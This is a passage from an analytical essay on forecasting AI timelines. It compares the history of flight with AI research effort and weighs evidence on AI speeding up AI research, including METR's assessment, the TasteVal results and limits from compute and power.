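| Computing used to train leading models | nearly fivefold | 1.6 | 3 years |

The choice of what to count therefore changes the answer elevenfold. The starting date also matters. Counting from AlexNet in 2012, 7 years of growing effort ended in 2019 and 11 years ended in 2023, and human-level AI did not arrive in either year. Counting from 2026, the same periods would end in 2033 and 2037.

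There is also no good reason to measure each technology's work in multiples of its own first year. Many universities and companies were already working on AI in 2012, while the Wrights had only a bicycle shop and one mechanic. If we measure effort in dollars instead, AI has already received more funding than the Apollo program did.

### What the formula leaves out

The simple formula treats effort on flight as constant for 66 years, which is badly wrong. Langley had a government grant of $50,000, or about $10,000 a year. Adding that to the Wrights' $1,000 gives a rough starting level of $400,000 a year in 2025 dollars. To reach Apollo's $42 billion 63 years later, spending had to grow by about 20% a year. If effort on the source case grows at a rate *h*, the formula becomes

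t = ln(1 + (g/h)(e^(hT) − 1)) / g

With *h* = 0.184 and *g* = 0.5, the answer is about 26 years instead of 7. Leaving Langley out raises it to 31, because effort on flight then starts from a lower level and must grow faster to reach the same peak. If effort on AI grew only as fast as effort on flight did, the answer would be 66 years again. The interval is shorter because effort on AI grows faster than effort on flight did, and the simple formula overstates that difference by assuming effort on flight was constant.

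Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones, however many people are available. Before Apollo, some scientists worried that astronauts would sink into the lunar surface. According to Dreier, NASA launched 21 robotic lunar missions in seven years to photograph the Moon, test landings and choose sites. More money could have paid for more probes at once, but the designers of a lander would still have had to wait for the results. If five of the 66 years consisted of steps that nobody could speed up, the 7 years in the example would become 12. AI has such steps too, since researchers can't learn how a large model turned out until its training finishes.

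Ideas may also get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats technological growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. It finds that research effort rose substantially in many industries, products and firms while research productivity fell sharply. For example, keeping up the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

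That history is less discouraging than it sounds, because chips kept improving as companies hired more people. There were about twenty doublings over the period, and each took about 15% more researchers than the last. But the difficulty grows with progress rather than with time, so if AI researchers get through twenty doublings in five years instead of forty, they will also face forty years' worth of added difficulty in those five years.

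### Aircraft did not design aircraft

People who reject the comparison with flight often point out that AI, unlike aeroplanes, already does part of the research that improves it. In the effort formula, this means *g* can rise as AI gets better.

AI companies now publish some evidence of how much AI helps with their research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. This figure measures activity, and some of those days produce nothing useful. OpenAI expects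 overall progress to rise more slowly than such figures. Its staff still decide what to study and which results to pursue.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on the question and interviewed about 15 employees. The team ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

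The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For example, if the pace of research took a year to double and each further doubling takes half as long as the one before, the next takes six months, the one after that takes three, and all further doublings fit within a single year. If each further doubling instead takes twice as long as the one before, the pace climbs slowly. A forecaster cannot determine from a single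 measured doubling which pattern AI is following.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the fullest case that AI will shorten the time technologies take to develop. They ask readers to imagine the technology of 1925–2025 arriving ten times as fast. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have come in late 1925, the Moon landing in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test about 200 days after the discovery of fission.

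The argument begins with how many AI systems companies could run as researchers. The computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, compared with 4% for human research effort. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI contributes little, but once AI does as much research as people do, the total starts to grow at nearly AI's rate.

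They estimate that making a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold, or nearly double every year. The simple effort formula would require only a 37-fold increase, but unlike their estimate, it leaves out duplicated work and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Even in their conservative scenario, where training computation stops growing once AI matches human researchers, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

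Physical experiments are the obvious obstacle, since extra effort does not make a drug trial run faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine did not, and that abundant AI labour could design far better experiments. To allow for the obstacle, they raise the required increase in effort from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, and they still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

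That allowance is a guess, and their conclusion depends on it. If research can go no faster than its experiments allow, no amount of extra thinking will speed it up. The argument also covers only what happens after AI matches human researchers, not when that will happen, although MacAskill and Moorhouse separately think it likely within two decades. A forecaster who wants a date for human-level AI needs to know how much AI speeds up research before then.

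### Can AI get more out of each experiment?

O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that experiments already hold AI research back. Engineers who work several times faster can write code in hours instead of days, but testing their ideas still requires power, clean data and time on a cluster of chips. O'Shei mentions informal reports by Anthropic staff of a twelvefold gain in productivity, far more than the doubling in overall progress.

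A formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law shows how both figures could be right. If AI speeds up a share *a* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Making 55% of the work twelve times faster gives an overall speed-up of 2. Making AI infinitely fast at the same 55% would raise this only to 2.2. Extending the twelvefold gain to 90% of the work would raise it to 5.7, so further acceleration depends much more on AI taking over new parts of research than on AI getting faster at the parts it already does. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, so O'Shei's limit may exist but still be some way off.

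Better judgement could ease the shortage of experiments, because a researcher who chooses well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use one chip for 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard.

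The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025; before then, doubling took 14 months.

The quality of the final result has not accelerated in this way, doubling every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can hold because progress on a problem slows as an attempt goes on. A model that ends slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier, so a small gain in quality can appear as a large reduction in computing. That reduction matters to a forecaster if researchers mainly need to reach known kinds of result with less computing, but if they need results that nobody has reached, the trend in quality is the relevant one.

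Jaffe and Sherburn also checked the solutions for new ideas. Every component of the 540 solutions submitted by models already existed in the literature, as did every component of about 1,600 further experiments from the best attempts. The same was true of the human experts' solutions, so the test shows little about whether people are more inventive than models. The problems were small and had quick, reliable scores. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, the advantage of two models roughly halved, though with so few problems this could be chance.

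The test also doesn't measure the ability to choose what to study, where AI appears weaker. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared research proposals that AI agents wrote from the literature available in 2025 with what scientists published in 2026. The agents matched the broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about which of two safety proposals was better 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and other researchers agree with them about 77% of the time.

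Using the faster TasteVal trend in the AI Futures Project's model moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that judgement on problems that need one chip improves at the same rate as judgement in research that uses many thousands of chips.

### What AI does inside the companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts of rapid acceleration rely on benchmarks that greatly overstate AI's ability to do real research. He compares the benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. Extrapolating from benchmark scores suggests that the best models of 1 September 2026 should complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's data is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times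 shorter, and his estimate for Google is about 9 minutes.

Part of that gap comes from comparing the best model anywhere with the models each company was using. Even for matching models, the benchmark estimate is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could reliably complete grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

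The 80% standard makes AI look especially weak. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher many hours if its failures are easy to spot.

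Company data have their own biases. Staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide progress. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. Naam also discusses the objections that some of the tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead. Even so, his comparison is good evidence that a benchmark score can't be converted directly into the amount of research AI can do.

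### Chips and power

Effort on AI cannot keep growing at its recent rate for long. If the four companies' investment kept growing 65% a year, it would exceed current US GDP in about eight years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before power and other limits stopped them. At the recent pace of one doubling every 5.2 months, that growth would take less than six years.

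Such a ceiling would not affect the 7-year example, which needs only a 34-fold increase in effort, but it would greatly lengthen the 26-year one, which needs a 500,000-fold increase. If effort grew by 65% a year and stopped at 10,000 times its starting level, it would reach the ceiling after 18 years with only about 2% of the work done. Finishing the rest at that constant level would bring the total to more than a century, longer than flight took.

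Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so they could keep research moving after hardware stops growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that AI could improve its own software fast enough for progress to accelerate without more hardware. O'Shei's objection is strongest here, because researchers have to test new algorithms on chips, and a chip running an AI researcher cannot run that researcher's experiment at the same time.
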